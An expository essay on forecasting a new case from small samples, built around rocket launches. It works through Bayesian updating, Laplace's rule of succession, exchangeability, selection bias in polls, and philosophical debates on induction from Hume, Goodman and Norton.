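# Inferring an unobserved case from a small sample: random draws, known structure and the choice of prior

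## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Predicting a new case from a handful of earlier ones is a basic problem in statistics and in epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and justified belief. Doctors face this problem with rare diseases, as do engineers with machines that have hardly run. The forecaster has a sample of observed cases and a target case whose outcome nobody has seen yet. The forecaster must state a probability for the target case and an error bar, an interval that shows how far off the estimate may be. Most reasonable methods give nearly the same answer when the sample contains thousands of closely similar cases, but with only ten, the answer depends heavily on which earlier cases the forecaster counts and what the forecaster assumed before counting them.

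Suppose a rocket has flown ten times and succeeded every time, and fourteen of twenty other new rocket versions succeeded on their first launch. (These figures are fictitious.) An engineer must predict the outcomes of (a) the same rocket's eleventh flight and (b) the first flight of a redesigned version.

For launch (a), it is natural to treat the eleventh flight as one more of the same kind. The design and the builders have not changed, and the engineer knows nothing that sets this flight apart from the earlier ones. Under this approach, called the random treatment, the forecaster predicts the target case as if it were another draw from the population that gave the sample. It requires only that the order of the flights make no difference to the engineer's probabilities, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. The flights need not have actually been drawn at random.

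Launch (b) fits less easily. The redesigned version shares a builder, and presumably many parts, with a rocket that has never failed. Like the twenty other versions, it has never flown. A forecaster who uses such similarities and differences to place the target case gives it the structured treatment.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, has to deal with both kinds of case. In its 2025 draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, the agency tells operators that a changed joint design or a refined guidance algorithm should leave past flights as relevant as before, but that an entirely new stage or a different type of propulsion can make them less relevant, or irrelevant. It counts the change from version 1.0 to version 1.1 of SpaceX's Falcon 9 as a significant upgrade. It also says that design defects and manufacturing faults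 are more likely to appear on a first flight, which is a reason to expect a higher chance of failure.

This guidance rests on a regulation published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules. An operator whose vehicle has flown fewer than two times must account for all earlier flights of vehicles that the operator or other developers built and launched "in similar circumstances". Once the vehicle has flown twice, the operator must account for the vehicle's own record. Even then, the FAA advises most operators to keep the similar vehicles in the calculation, because one vehicle's flights are a small data set. The random treatment of launch (a) is therefore a simplification, since it ignores the other twenty versions.

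The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) gives real figures for both launches. For a vehicle with ten successes in ten flights, the agency set the failure probability of the eleventh at 0.07, with bounds of 0.00 and 0.15. The upper bound is the failure rate at which ten straight successes would have a one-in-five chance, and 0.07 is the midpoint between that rate and zero. For first and second launches from 1980 to 2002, the agency counted 8 failures in 11 attempts by developers who had never launched successfully, and 5 in 18 by experienced ones. The fictitious 14 successes in 20 are close to the experienced developers' 13 in 18.

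Using earlier flights to predict later ones assumes that the later ones will resemble them. The philosopher David Hume questioned this kind of assumption in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Bread has nourished people before, but he asked "why this experience should be extended to future times, and to other objects", which may resemble the old ones only in appearance. Logic alone cannot give the reason, since the course of nature could change without contradiction. Nor can experience, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so the argument would be circular. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle and describes philosophers as still divided over whether the problem can be solved. Hume thought that custom, not reason, leads people to draw such inferences, and he did not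 advise them to stop. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, his argument became the standard sceptical problem only in the twentieth century. For the engineer, it means that ten flights cannot themselves establish that the eleventh will be like them, still less that a redesigned rocket will be.

### Bayes' theorem

Calculation can show where that assumption enters, but it can't remove it. The calculation uses probabilities, which frequentists and Bayesians interpret differently. Frequentists define a probability as the share of a long run of repetitions in which the outcome occurs, while Bayesians define it as a degree of belief that a person holds on the available evidence and revises as more comes in. The method below follows the Bayesian interpretation, since it assigns a probability to the rocket's unknown success rate.

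Call that rate θ (theta). It is the share of flights that would succeed if the same rocket flew a great many times under the same conditions. Before looking at the results, the engineer spreads belief over the possible values of θ, and this distribution is the prior, p(θ). The likelihood, p(E | θ), is the probability of the observed results E if θ has a given value. For ten successes in ten independent flights it is θ¹⁰. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

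p(θ | E) = p(E | θ) × p(θ) / p(E)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the engineer's distribution for the rate after seeing the results. The term p(E) is the probability of the results averaged over the prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior add up to 1.

A small example shows why the formula is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes updating on evidence as setting the probability of every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then rescaling the rest by a common factor. Suppose the engineer thinks only two rates are possible, 0.70 and 0.95, and gives each a probability of 0.5. Before the flights, the probability that the rate is 0.70 and all ten succeed is 0.5 × 0.70¹⁰, or 0.014. The probability that the rate is 0.95 and all ten succeed is 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰, or 0.299. The remaining 0.687 belongs to series with at least one failure, which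 ten successes exclude. Dividing 0.014 and 0.299 by their sum, 0.313, gives 0.045 for the lower rate and 0.955 for the higher.

To get the probability that the next flight succeeds, the engineer averages the two success rates, weighting each by its posterior probability: 0.045 × 0.70 + 0.955 × 0.95 = 0.94. This average is called the predictive probability. It is slightly below 0.95 because, after ten successes, there is still a 4.5% chance that the rocket is the less reliable one.

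### The Beta distribution as a store of counts

A real rocket's rate could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For that situation the most convenient prior is the Beta distribution, a family of curves that two positive numbers, a and b, determine. The height of the curve at θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). The likelihood of s successes and f failures is proportional to θ^s × (1−θ)^f. Multiplying them only adds the exponents, so the product is another Beta curve:

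Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + successes, b + failures)

The mean of a Beta distribution is a/(a+b), which is also the predictive probability that the next flight succeeds. So a and b act as counts of successes and failures, with some of the counts coming from real flights and the rest representing what the engineer believed beforehand.

For launch (a), suppose the prior is Beta(1, 1), a flat curve under which every rate is equally plausible. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives θ¹⁰. The area under θ¹⁰ between 0 and 1 is 1/11, so rescaling to an area of 1 gives the posterior 11θ¹⁰, which is Beta(11, 1). The prediction for flight eleven is the average of θ over this posterior, which equals the area under 11θ¹¹, or 11/12 (0.92). Entering the flights one at a time gives the same result. The prediction starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one success and 3/4 after two, and reaches 11/12 after ten.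 If flight eleven then failed, the posterior would become Beta(11, 2) and the prediction for flight twelve would drop to 11/13 (0.85).

Henderson gives the general formula for balls drawn from an urn. After n white balls in N draws, the probability that the next is white is (n+1)/(N+2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The FAA accepted the same estimate in 2005 for vehicles with at least two flights, and described the flat prior as "one hypothetical failure in two hypothetical flights". Laplace's rule gives launch (a) a failure probability of 1/12, or about 0.08, and the agency's own table gives 0.07, so the choice of method hardly matters for this launch.

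The probability that launch (b) succeeds is 0.92 if the redesigned rocket counts as one more flight of the old one, and 0.68 if it counts as one more first launch. The second figure is the mean of Beta(15, 7), or 15/22, which comes from updating Beta(1, 1) on the 20 first launches. Both calculations are correct, and Bayes' theorem does not determine which set of launches the engineer should use.

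Both numbers depend on two assumptions. The engineer treated the flights as independent trials with a single fixed rate, like draws from an urn, and Henderson reports a persistent worry that much of the world is not like an urn. The engineer also began with a flat prior, and statisticians and philosophers still dispute which prior to use when little is known. On one view that Henderson sets out, assumptions like these build Hume's resemblance between past and future into the calculation. Laplace knew that the rule could mislead. He used it to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, then remarked that the probability is far greater for anyone who, besides the count of past sunrises, knows what governs the days and seasons.

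### Three sources of uncertainty

The engineer is uncertain about a launch because the outcome depends partly on chance, the rate is unknown, and the sample may not be relevant to this launch. New data affects each of these sources of uncertainty differently, so it helps to treat them separately.

Even if the engineer knew the success rate exactly, the outcome of the next flight would still be uncertain. A rocket with a success rate of 11/12 fails one time in twelve on average, and a longer flight record does not change that. Knowing what causes failures can sometimes reduce the uncertainty. The FAA gives the example of the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, where, before the loss of Challenger, leakage past the O-ring seals varied with the air temperature. Someone who knew only the overall rate would have attributed that variation to chance.

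More flights of the same rocket reduce uncertainty about its success rate. Ten successes in ten flights are compatible with a fairly mediocre rocket, since one with a true rate of 0.80 has about one chance in nine of such a run. Under Beta(11, 1), the probability that the rate is below 0.80 is 0.80¹¹, or 0.09. For a rocket with 109 successes in 118 flights, the distribution is Beta(110, 10), which has the same mean of 0.92 but a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 0.025 instead of 0.077. The two rockets get the same prediction for the next launch, but the second rocket's rate is known more precisely. One failure would lower the prediction to 0.85 for the first rocket and only to 0.91 for the second.

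Neither calculation accounts for doubt about whether the sample applies to the case. In its 2005 guide, the FAA asked analysts to account separately for the limits of sample size and for how far the data apply to the particular system. This distinction matters most for launch (b). If the old rocket had flown 1,000 times without a failure, we would know its success rate almost exactly. Treating the redesigned version as one more flight of the old rocket would then give 1001/1002, or 0.999, while treating it as one more first launch would still give 0.68. The gap between the two answers would have grown from 0.24 to 0.32, because another 990 flights of the old design provide no information about how much the redesign changed.

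## Deciding whether the new case can be treated as a random draw

The figure of 0.92 for launch (a) depends on treating the eleventh flight as another in the same series. Statisticians and philosophers have offered three grounds for doing so. One is a physical sampling procedure, such as a lottery, that gives every member of a population the same chance of being sampled. Another is the forecaster's judgement that the cases are exchangeable. Some philosophers also hold that it is enough to have no reason to think the sample is unrepresentative.

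Random selection would be the strongest reason to treat launch (a) as a random draw. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, likens random sampling to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough if the pot has been stirred, however big the pot is. But the rocket's flights weren't randomly selected. The first ten are in the sample because they came first, and no procedure could have picked flights that had not yet happened. Any prediction of the future from the past has this limitation, so for launch (a) the engineer has to rely on exchangeability or on the absence of contrary evidence.

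### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

If an engineer's beliefs about three flights are exchangeable, the sequences SSF, SFS and FSS must be equally probable, where S is a success and F is a failure. SSS may be far more probable than any of them, because exchangeability only requires equal probability for sequences that contain the same results in a different order.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence with a known rate. If the engineer were sure that the success rate was 0.80 and that flights did not affect one another, then even after ten successes the engineer would still give the eleventh flight a 0.80 probability of success. Exchangeability also allows the engineer to learn from the flights, so that each success can raise the probability of the next.

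*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) explains such beliefs with a set of urns. For eleven flights, there are twelve urns of eleven tickets each, with the number of success tickets running from zero in the first urn to eleven in the last. If we pick an urn, giving each the probability that the engineer assigns to that total number of successes, and then blindly draw out all its tickets, each pattern of eleven results has the same probability as the engineer gives it. This is because exchangeability and blind drawing both make all orders with the same total equally probable. Twelve probabilities, one for each urn, are therefore enough to describe the engineer's beliefs about all 2,048 possible patterns.

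In 1931 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the corresponding theorem for a series without end. As the number of flights grows, the share of success tickets in an urn becomes a rate θ between 0 and 1, and the draws become independent trials. The probability of any particular order of s successes in n flights is then

∫ θ^s × (1−θ)^(n−s) × p(θ) dθ

which is the likelihood averaged over a prior. So someone who judges an unending series exchangeable has the same beliefs as someone who thinks there is a fixed unknown rate, holds a prior about it, and treats the flights as independent once the rate is given. The earlier calculation for launch (a) assumed all of this. De Finetti derived it from a single judgement about order, and the engineer need not believe that the rocket has a "true" rate at all.

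The condition "without end" is necessary. Suppose a builder has eleven engines, exactly one of which will fail, and flies them in random order. The eleven results are exchangeable, but each success makes it more likely that the next engine will fail. No prior over a fixed failure rate can make failure more likely after a success.

De Finetti also showed that, for almost any prior, the posterior concentrates around the observed frequency after enough observations. Zabell considers this an answer to Hume, because people who judge past and future observations exchangeable must, to be consistent, expect future frequencies to resemble past ones. But the theorem assumes exchangeability, so it gives no reason to judge the eleventh flight exchangeable with the first ten.

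Exchangeability also does not guarantee learning from the sample. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, points out that a strictly subjective Bayesian must accept any consistent prior, including those under which the sample has no influence on the prediction. For example, an engineer who gives the same probability to all 2,048 patterns of success and failure over eleven flights has exchangeable beliefs, but will still give the eleventh flight a 1/2 probability of success after ten successes.

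Williamson also reports the philosopher Donald Gillies's objection that exchangeability usually suits only outcomes one already believes to be objectively independent. If Gillies is right, judging flights exchangeable mostly amounts to judging the launch process stable. The restatement is still useful, because an engineer who can't say whether a process is stable can often say whether a different order of results would change the prediction. Conformal prediction, a method for setting error bars, requires only that the data be exchangeable.

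### Laplace's rule of succession

Exchangeability alone does not give 11/12. The engineer also has to say how probable each total was before the first flight. Laplace's rule follows from treating all totals as equally probable, which for eleven flights means 1/12 for each number of successes from 0 to 11. After ten successes only two patterns remain possible:

- Eleven successes, which had a probability of 1/12.
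- Ten successes and then a failure. A total of ten successes had a probability of 1/12, but the failure could have come on any of the eleven flights, so this particular order had only 1/132.

The probability of an eleventh success is therefore (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/132) = 11/12.

The general rule comes out the same way. Write C(n, s) for the number of orders in which s successes can occur in n flights. Any one of these orders has a probability of 1 / [(n+1) × C(n, s)]. The same order with one more success at the end has a probability of 1 / [(n+2) × C(n+1, s+1)]. The probability that the next flight succeeds is the longer pattern's probability divided by the shorter one's. Since C(n+1, s+1) = C(n, s) × (n+1)/(s+1), this comes to

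(s+1) / (n+2)

The answer does not depend on how many flights are still to come, so it is the same whether the rocket will fly eleven times or a thousand. The Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier found this in 1799, and the philosopher C. D. Broad published it again in 1918. The answer also matches the result from a flat prior over θ. Zabell shows that they match because both sets of assumptions assign the same probability to every pattern, which makes them equivalent.

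Engineers who agree that the flights are exchangeable and have seen the same record can still differ considerably in their predictions, depending on whether they assume that all totals are equally probable. Exchangeability by itself implies that, after ten successes, the odds on another are 11 × (prior probability of eleven successes in eleven flights) / (prior probability of ten in eleven). If an engineer thought these two totals equally probable, the odds are 11 to 1. If she thought ten successes twice as probable as eleven, the odds are 5.5 to 1, a probability of 0.85. If she thought eleven twice as probable as ten, they are 22 to 1, a probability of 0.96.

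Broad noticed that the rule also gives a long run of further successes a much lower probability than a single one. Under Laplace's assumption, if the first n flights succeeded, the probability that all N flights will succeed is (n+1)/(N+1). After ten successes, the probability that the next ten flights all succeed is 11/21, or 0.52. For the next hundred it is 11/111, or 0.10. Critics regarded this as a serious defect. Zabell traces it to the prior, because anyone who treats every total number of successes as equally probable has given a perfect record over 110 flights a probability of only 1/111 before the first launch.

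### The argument from representative samples

The philosophers Donald Williams, in 1947, and David Stove, in 1986, tried to justify inference from samples by counting alone. *Randomness and the Justification of Induction* (Campbell and Franklin, 2004) defends their argument.

1. If 99 of the 100 balls in a barrel are red, and nothing else relevant is known, the next ball out will be red with a probability of 0.99.
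2. Now take a population, such as all ravens, and imagine every possible sample of 1,000 ravens. As a matter of arithmetic, the great majority of these samples contain roughly the same share of black birds as the population does, whatever that share is.
3. The ravens that people have actually observed make up one of these samples. Getting it is like drawing a ball from a barrel in which nearly all the balls are red, so it probably matches the population.
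4. If a sample matches a population, the population matches the sample. So if 95% of the observed ravens are black, probably about 95% of all ravens are.

Williams and Stove thought they had answered Hume because no step in their argument requires nature to be uniform. They claimed only that the conclusion was probable. In Stove's proof, as reconstructed in the essay *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism*, at least 99% of samples of 250,000 come within one percentage point of the population's share. Samples of about 17,000 would be enough for this result.

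Critics mostly attacked step 3. In a 1987 review of Stove's book, Marcus Giaquinto replied that a lot depends on how people obtain the sample. Suppose many ravens are not black, but those ravens live in remote places where hardly anyone sees them. Observed samples will then contain too many black birds, even though most possible samples are representative. Another reviewer, M. B. Brown, wrote in the same year that Stove had given no grounds for assuming a fair sampling procedure. Any evidence for one would itself be inductive, so relying on it would make the argument circular in the way Hume described.

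Indurkhya (1990), in *Some remarks on the Rationality of Induction*, likewise argued that the proof relies on an unstated assumption about randomness. In one of his examples, someone inside a sealed room with a million balls passes out one ball at a time and takes each one back. Indurkhya thinks that even if 95% of 3,000 balls passed out this way were black, a rational person would hesitate to say that 95% of the balls in the room are black, because the person inside might be using the same two balls over and over.

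Indurkhya also argued that any sample from one stretch of a longer range, such as the past, is open to a version of Nelson Goodman's "grue" paradox. Goodman pointed out that the same observations always fit more than one rule. The rocket's ten successes fit the rules "this rocket succeeds" and "this rocket succeeds up to flight ten and fails afterwards" equally well.

Campbell and Franklin reply that the forecaster needs only to have no reason to think the sample biased, and does not need to know that it is random. Someone who decides in advance to take ball number 85 from the barrel is not choosing at random, but should still expect a red ball if nothing suggests that ball 85 is unusual. Williams had called the demand for proof of an unbiased sample "extortionate and self-contradictory", because anyone who knew that the sample matched the population would already know the population.

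Campbell and Franklin think the counterexamples work only because they contain a reason for suspicion. A stranger passing balls through a slot looks like a trick, and people already know that the colour of birds varies from place to place. Williams and Stove would not generalise in such cases either. Campbell and Franklin also argue that even a defender of random sampling has to reason from "most samples drawn this way match" to "this one probably does", which they consider the same kind of inference.

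This last comparison is weaker than it looks, because a lottery gives a physical reason why every possible sample was equally likely. Without a lottery, the only basis for treating the samples as equally likely is ignorance. The essay on Stove's argument illustrates this with an urn of 999 white balls and one black ball. A partition separates the black ball from the rest, and the person drawing knows that the draw will come from the black ball's side. That person should not expect a white ball, even though almost all the balls in the urn are white.

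The gap closes only if each representative sample is as likely to be drawn as each unrepresentative one. The essay's author can find no support for this except the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probabilities when nothing favours any of them. That principle gives different answers depending on how one lists the possibilities. If someone applies it to whether a demon has rigged the sample, the probability of rigging is 1/2, and the probability that the sample is representative can no longer be 0.99. Campbell and Franklin would dismiss the demon as one of a great many bare possibilities that cancel out, but that reply also relies on the principle of indifference.

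The essay also answers one of the critics' objections, that a sample from the past can't be a random sample of past and future together. Suppose a tube holds 100 white balls in single file, and someone draws a number from a hat and paints the ball in that position black. The ball at the end of the tube isn't chosen at random, but it has a 0.99 probability of being white because the black ball's position was random. In the same way, the first ten flights can be a fair guide to the eleventh if whatever causes failures is unrelated to the order of the flights.

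That condition is again exchangeability. Treating every possible sample of ten as equally likely means treating all orders with the same total as equally likely, as in Zabell's urns. So having no reason for suspicion doesn't give the engineer a separate argument for 0.92. At best it is a reason to judge the flights exchangeable, and a weak one if nobody has checked for problems.

### Samples of ten

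Campbell and Franklin state the argument only for samples that are not small. In a large population split evenly between successes and failures, about 96% of samples of 100 come within ten percentage points of the true share. Only 66% of samples of ten do, namely those with four, five or six successes. If a match has to be within five points, only samples with exactly five successes qualify, and they make up 25% of the total. Most samples of ten then do not match their population, so the argument fails at step 2.

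These percentages describe samples that nobody has looked at yet, but the engineer has already seen ten successes in ten. That record is within ten points of the rocket's true rate only if the rate is at least 0.90. The probability of this is 1 − 0.90¹¹, or 0.69, with a flat prior, and 0.955 with only the two rates from the earlier example, 0.70 and 0.95. The engineer can't determine which probability is right by counting possible samples.

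Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, adapts Williams's reasoning to forecasts. Take a large set of predictions and, for each one, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability. The average of these differences is the calibration error, which is positive when the stated probabilities are too high. Now consider all possible samples of d predictions from the set. The share of samples whose average error misses the whole set's by ε or more, in a given direction, is at most

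exp(−dε²/2)

Suppose the error is 0.20 over the whole set but below 0.05 in a sample, so that ε is 0.15. With ten predictions the bound is 89%, which rules out almost nothing. It falls to 10.5% with 200 predictions (Höltgen rounds this to "less than 10%"), 5% with 267 and 0.4% with 500.

The bound is a worst case, and the true share is usually lower. Even with fair sampling, a forecaster who always gives a 0.90 chance of success to rockets whose true success rate is 0.70 will see at least nine successes in ten launches about 15% of the time, and will then look accurate or even cautious. Höltgen does not offer the result as a justification of induction, and it helps only where there is reason to think that the past predictions are an unbiased sample of the whole set.

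### How selection distorts a sample

Fair sampling is hard to do without, even when data are plentiful. Meng derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and ρ is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. If a candidate's supporters are slightly less willing to answer a poll than other people, ρ is slightly negative and the poll understates the candidate's support. The formula is pure algebra, so it holds however the sample came about, provided the recorded answers are true.

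Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√N for a population of size N. Without it, even a seemingly negligible correlation can cause large errors in a large population. From a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for Trump voters. He imagined a pool of polls covering 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. In an evenly split electorate, that correlation would arise if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answered. Trump's share of the pool would then be 47.5%. A random sample of about 400 people would be as accurate on average. Someone who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, when it should be about 5.

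The bias was still there in 2024. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied the formula to unweighted data from a survey of 60,000 Americans and found a correlation of −0.0044 for Trump voters, or −0.0030 after adjusting for turnout. The state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but each was equivalent to a random sample of only 12 to 22. The sample of 4,222 Texans was equivalent to 19 random respondents, and the sample of 88 people from Wyoming to 17. The problem also occurs outside elections. In India in 2021, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents estimated the share of vaccinated adults less accurately than one with 2,700, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023).

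Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because ρ compares people in the sample with people outside it. Estimates have to come from similar cases where the true answer later became known. Chooi corrected the 2024 state estimates using the average correlation from 2016, which reduced the typical error in Trump's share from 13 percentage points to 5. The correction worked because the bias had stayed about the same for eight years, and Chooi warns that it may change.

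Small samples mislead people less, as Meng notes, because their error bars are wide enough to cover a modest bias. In a poll of ten people, a bias of 2.5 points hardly matters beside a standard error of 16 points. But a large bias can also go undetected in a small sample. Suppose the rocket eventually flies 100 times and succeeds 80 times, including the first ten. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.17 between being an early flight and succeeding, far larger than anything in the election data. Perhaps the early missions were easier. But ten flights drawn at random from those 100 would also all be successes about one time in ten, so the outcomes alone can't show whether the early record reflects bias or luck.

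### Signs that a case is not a random draw

Exchangeability rules out trends, so a trend is the easiest warning sign to test for. Suppose a rocket has failed three times in ten flights. If order makes no difference, the 120 ways to place the failures are equally likely, so the chance that they fall on the first three flights is 1 in 120. An engineer who sees that pattern will suspect that the builders fixed something and will predict a better eleventh flight than if the last three had failed, which means the engineer does not consider the flights exchangeable.

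This test can't be used for launch (a), because ten successes can come in only one order. A rocket that is getting worse has the same record as a stable one until a launch fails. The engineer has to look at measurements that vary even when flights succeed, such as O-ring leakage on the space shuttle.

Selection is harder to detect because the cases that would reveal it are missing. Among twenty rockets that all have a true success rate of 0.80, about two will succeed on all of their first ten flights. Someone who hears of those two only because of their records and applies Laplace's rule will estimate a 0.92 chance of success on the next flight for both. So it helps to ask how a case came to attention and whether anyone would have reported a worse record. Selection can also affect the target case. If the operator has saved its heaviest payload for flight eleven, that flight is not typical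 of the series, even if the first ten were a fair sample.

Cases from one place or period also deserve some suspicion, but how much depends on the subject. Campbell and Franklin accept that swans are white in some regions and black in others, and that a poll of one suburb can misrepresent a city. But they see no point in measuring the specific gravity of a new substance in different parts of the world. A farmer comparing two varieties of seed should not plant each in its own half of the field, because soil often varies across it, but can ignore the colour of the seed packets. People use background knowledge to decide which differences to worry about, an idea that the philosopher John Norton has developed into a general theory of induction.

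The obvious problem with launch (b) is that the process has changed. The engineer can test for exchangeability by imagining two records of eleven flights, one in which only the third flight of the old rocket failed and one in which only the redesigned rocket failed. If the engineer's beliefs were exchangeable, the two records would be equally probable. But new designs bring new defects, so the engineer should consider the second record more probable.

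The old record may still be informative. The engineer can treat the old rocket's flights as exchangeable with one another, and do the same for the first launches of twenty other versions, without treating flights from different groups as exchangeable. Statisticians call this partial exchangeability. To decide how far the results in one group bear on the other, or on the redesigned rocket, the engineer needs to know what the rockets have in common.

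## Deciding whether known facts connect the sample to the new case

Any two rockets have countless things in common, and most of these have no bearing on whether a launch succeeds. The engineer needs a way to tell which shared features justify a prediction from one rocket to another. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that only facts about the subject can settle this, and that neither a large sample nor the form of the argument can take their place. He compares two inferences:

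- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

Chemistry textbooks report an element's melting point after measurements on a few samples, but nobody would generalize about wax from the same number. Samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures of hydrocarbons. Even if we tested a thousand more samples from one candle factory, we would learn little about wax from elsewhere.

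In Norton's terms, the fact about elements "licenses" the inference about bismuth, meaning it makes the conclusion likely given the samples. The conclusion isn't certain, because some elements, such as sulfur, exist in several forms with different melting points.

With the right background fact, even a tiny sample can support a general claim. Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, gives the example of Marie Curie, who saw that a little radium chloride in her laboratory formed crystals like those of barium chloride and inferred that all radium chloride does. She could have described the same crystals as things in Paris or at 20°C, but few such descriptions would have supported a general claim. More than a century of crystallography had shown which properties carry over from one sample to the next. The remaining risk was that radium chloride would crystallise differently under other conditions.

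### The "grue" problem

Goodman's "grue" paradox shows why the form of an argument can't determine whether a sample supports a conclusion about a new case. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future time T, or blue and not examined before T. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. The argument that all emeralds are grue because all observed emeralds are grue has the same form as the argument about green, and uses the same stones as evidence. But the two conclusions contradict each other about emeralds first examined after T.

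Goodman argued that we can't exclude "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on the words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before T and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before T and bleen otherwise.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine answered that green things form a natural kind and grue things do not. Norton objects that no general rule picks out the natural kinds. Scientists identify them from the central terms of their current theories, so Quine's answer still depends on facts about the subject. It also doesn't settle how strong an inference is. Restricting the rule to "uniform" groups fails for a similar reason. Unless we mention particular facts about bismuth and wax, "uniform" can only mean "such that the rule works".

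For launch (b), the competing rules are "this builder's rockets succeed" and "this builder's rockets succeed unless they have a new engine". More flights of the old rocket could not help us choose between them, but knowledge of engines might.

Norton takes the same view of probability. In the preface to *The Material Theory of Induction*, he says that probabilistic methods work very well in fields where the facts support them, but denies that they are a default for every field. The Beta calculation for launch (a) therefore also needs factual support, such as evidence that the builder makes every rocket in the same way.

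He therefore advises writing down the particular fact that a prediction needs. If the engineer doubts a general rule, such as "observed patterns continue", nobody can say how reliable the rule is or improve it. Once she has written down the particular fact, she can look for evidence about it.

### Objections to Norton's theory

Chemists learned by induction that elements are uniform. That inference also needed a fact to license it, and so did the inference behind that fact. In 2003 Norton replied that following this chain back merely retraces the reasons scientists give for their beliefs, and that it might end harmlessly in "brute facts of experience". The philosophers John Worrall and Thomas Kelly found this inadequate. Kelly argued that just before a person gains their first piece of inductive knowledge, they know only particular observations and their logical consequences, so they have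 no general fact to license the first step.

Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, answers that scientists can adopt the fact they need as a provisional hypothesis and draw inferences with its help, but must later find support for it or give up the inferences. On this account, facts in one field can support facts in another, sometimes in a circle, rather than only supporting more general facts. For example, Einstein's E = mc² identified mass with energy, so chemists' evidence that mass is conserved also supports the conservation of energy, and physicists' evidence about energy supports the conservation of mass. Norton distinguishes such circles from that of a crystal gazer who consults the crystal ball about whether crystal balls are reliable, because people could defend too many bad methods that way.

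This answers Kelly's objection by explaining how a science can get started, but it is a weaker answer to Hume. Mutual support shows that a set of claims fits together and fits the observations so far, but a grue-like set, in which all the same regularities end at T, would fit those observations too. Norton thinks he has dissolved Hume's problem, because the problem is to justify a universal rule, and he denies that such a rule exists. But in *Reply by the Author* he concedes that he has no simple demonstration that a mature science is secure. People have to check it part by part, as they would a vast building in which no two parts share a design.

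Norton's defence will not satisfy someone who doubts all inductive inferences at once. But that doubt applies equally to inferences about bismuth and wax, so it gives the engineer no reason to trust one comparison less than another. A more relevant limit for her is that the defence is strongest for mature sciences. Norton accepts that in a young science some licensing claims still lack support of their own. Claims about a new rocket engine often lack it too.

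Dawid (2015), in *Turning Norton's Dome Against Material Induction*, objects to material induction using a case from Norton's own work on Newtonian physics. A particle rests on top of a perfectly smooth dome with a special shape. If r is its distance from the top along the surface, Newton's second law becomes r″ = √r, where r″ is the acceleration. A particle that stays at the top forever (r = 0) satisfies this equation. So does a particle that stays there until any time T and then slides off in any direction, with r = (t − T)⁴/144. Newton's laws allow all these motions and give no probabilities for them.

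Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, imagines 20,000 trials in which the particle always waits 16.8 seconds and then slides. It seems reasonable to expect the same on the next trial, yet no known fact about the dome supports that expectation. If the expectation is justified, some good inferences don't need a fact to license them.

Norton's reply, as Peden reports it, depends on whether the pattern leads physicists to doubt that their theory is complete. If it does, they will look for a better theory, which will justify the prediction. If they remain certain that the theory is complete, the pattern gives them no reason to expect another wait of 16.8 seconds, just as 20,000 blacks in a row should not influence a gambler who is certain that a roulette wheel is fair.

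Peden rejects the comparison with roulette because the gambler's model gives black a probability of 1/2 on every spin, whatever came before, while the dome model gives no probabilities. Peden also denies that the pattern counts against the theory, because the theory never made it unlikely. Physicists would probably look for a new law, as Norton expects. But they would be relying on a general belief that such regularities have causes, which is the kind of sweeping principle Norton set out to replace.

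Peden defends Norton differently, by arguing that the number of trials can itself license the inference. If the dome's trials are finite in number, over 99% of all possible sets of 20,000 trials match the full set to within one percentage point, so the observed set probably does too. This is the Williams–Stove argument applied to a single case. Peden assumes that the outcome is not grue-like and that nothing suggests a biased sample. He notes that Norton had never required knowledge of fair sampling. However, Norton says in his later book that some inferences do need assurance that the sampling was appropriate, which weakens the defence. The argument also would not help a forecaster with only ten flights, who would need more specific facts than the number of cases because many samples of ten are unrepresentative.

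Reiss (2019), in *What Are the Drivers of Induction?*, agrees that facts, rather than any universal form, support inferences. He argues that theories, idealisations, purposes and several kinds of norm also support them. Early crystallographers, for instance, generalised from single crystals using René-Just Haüy's false theory that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form.

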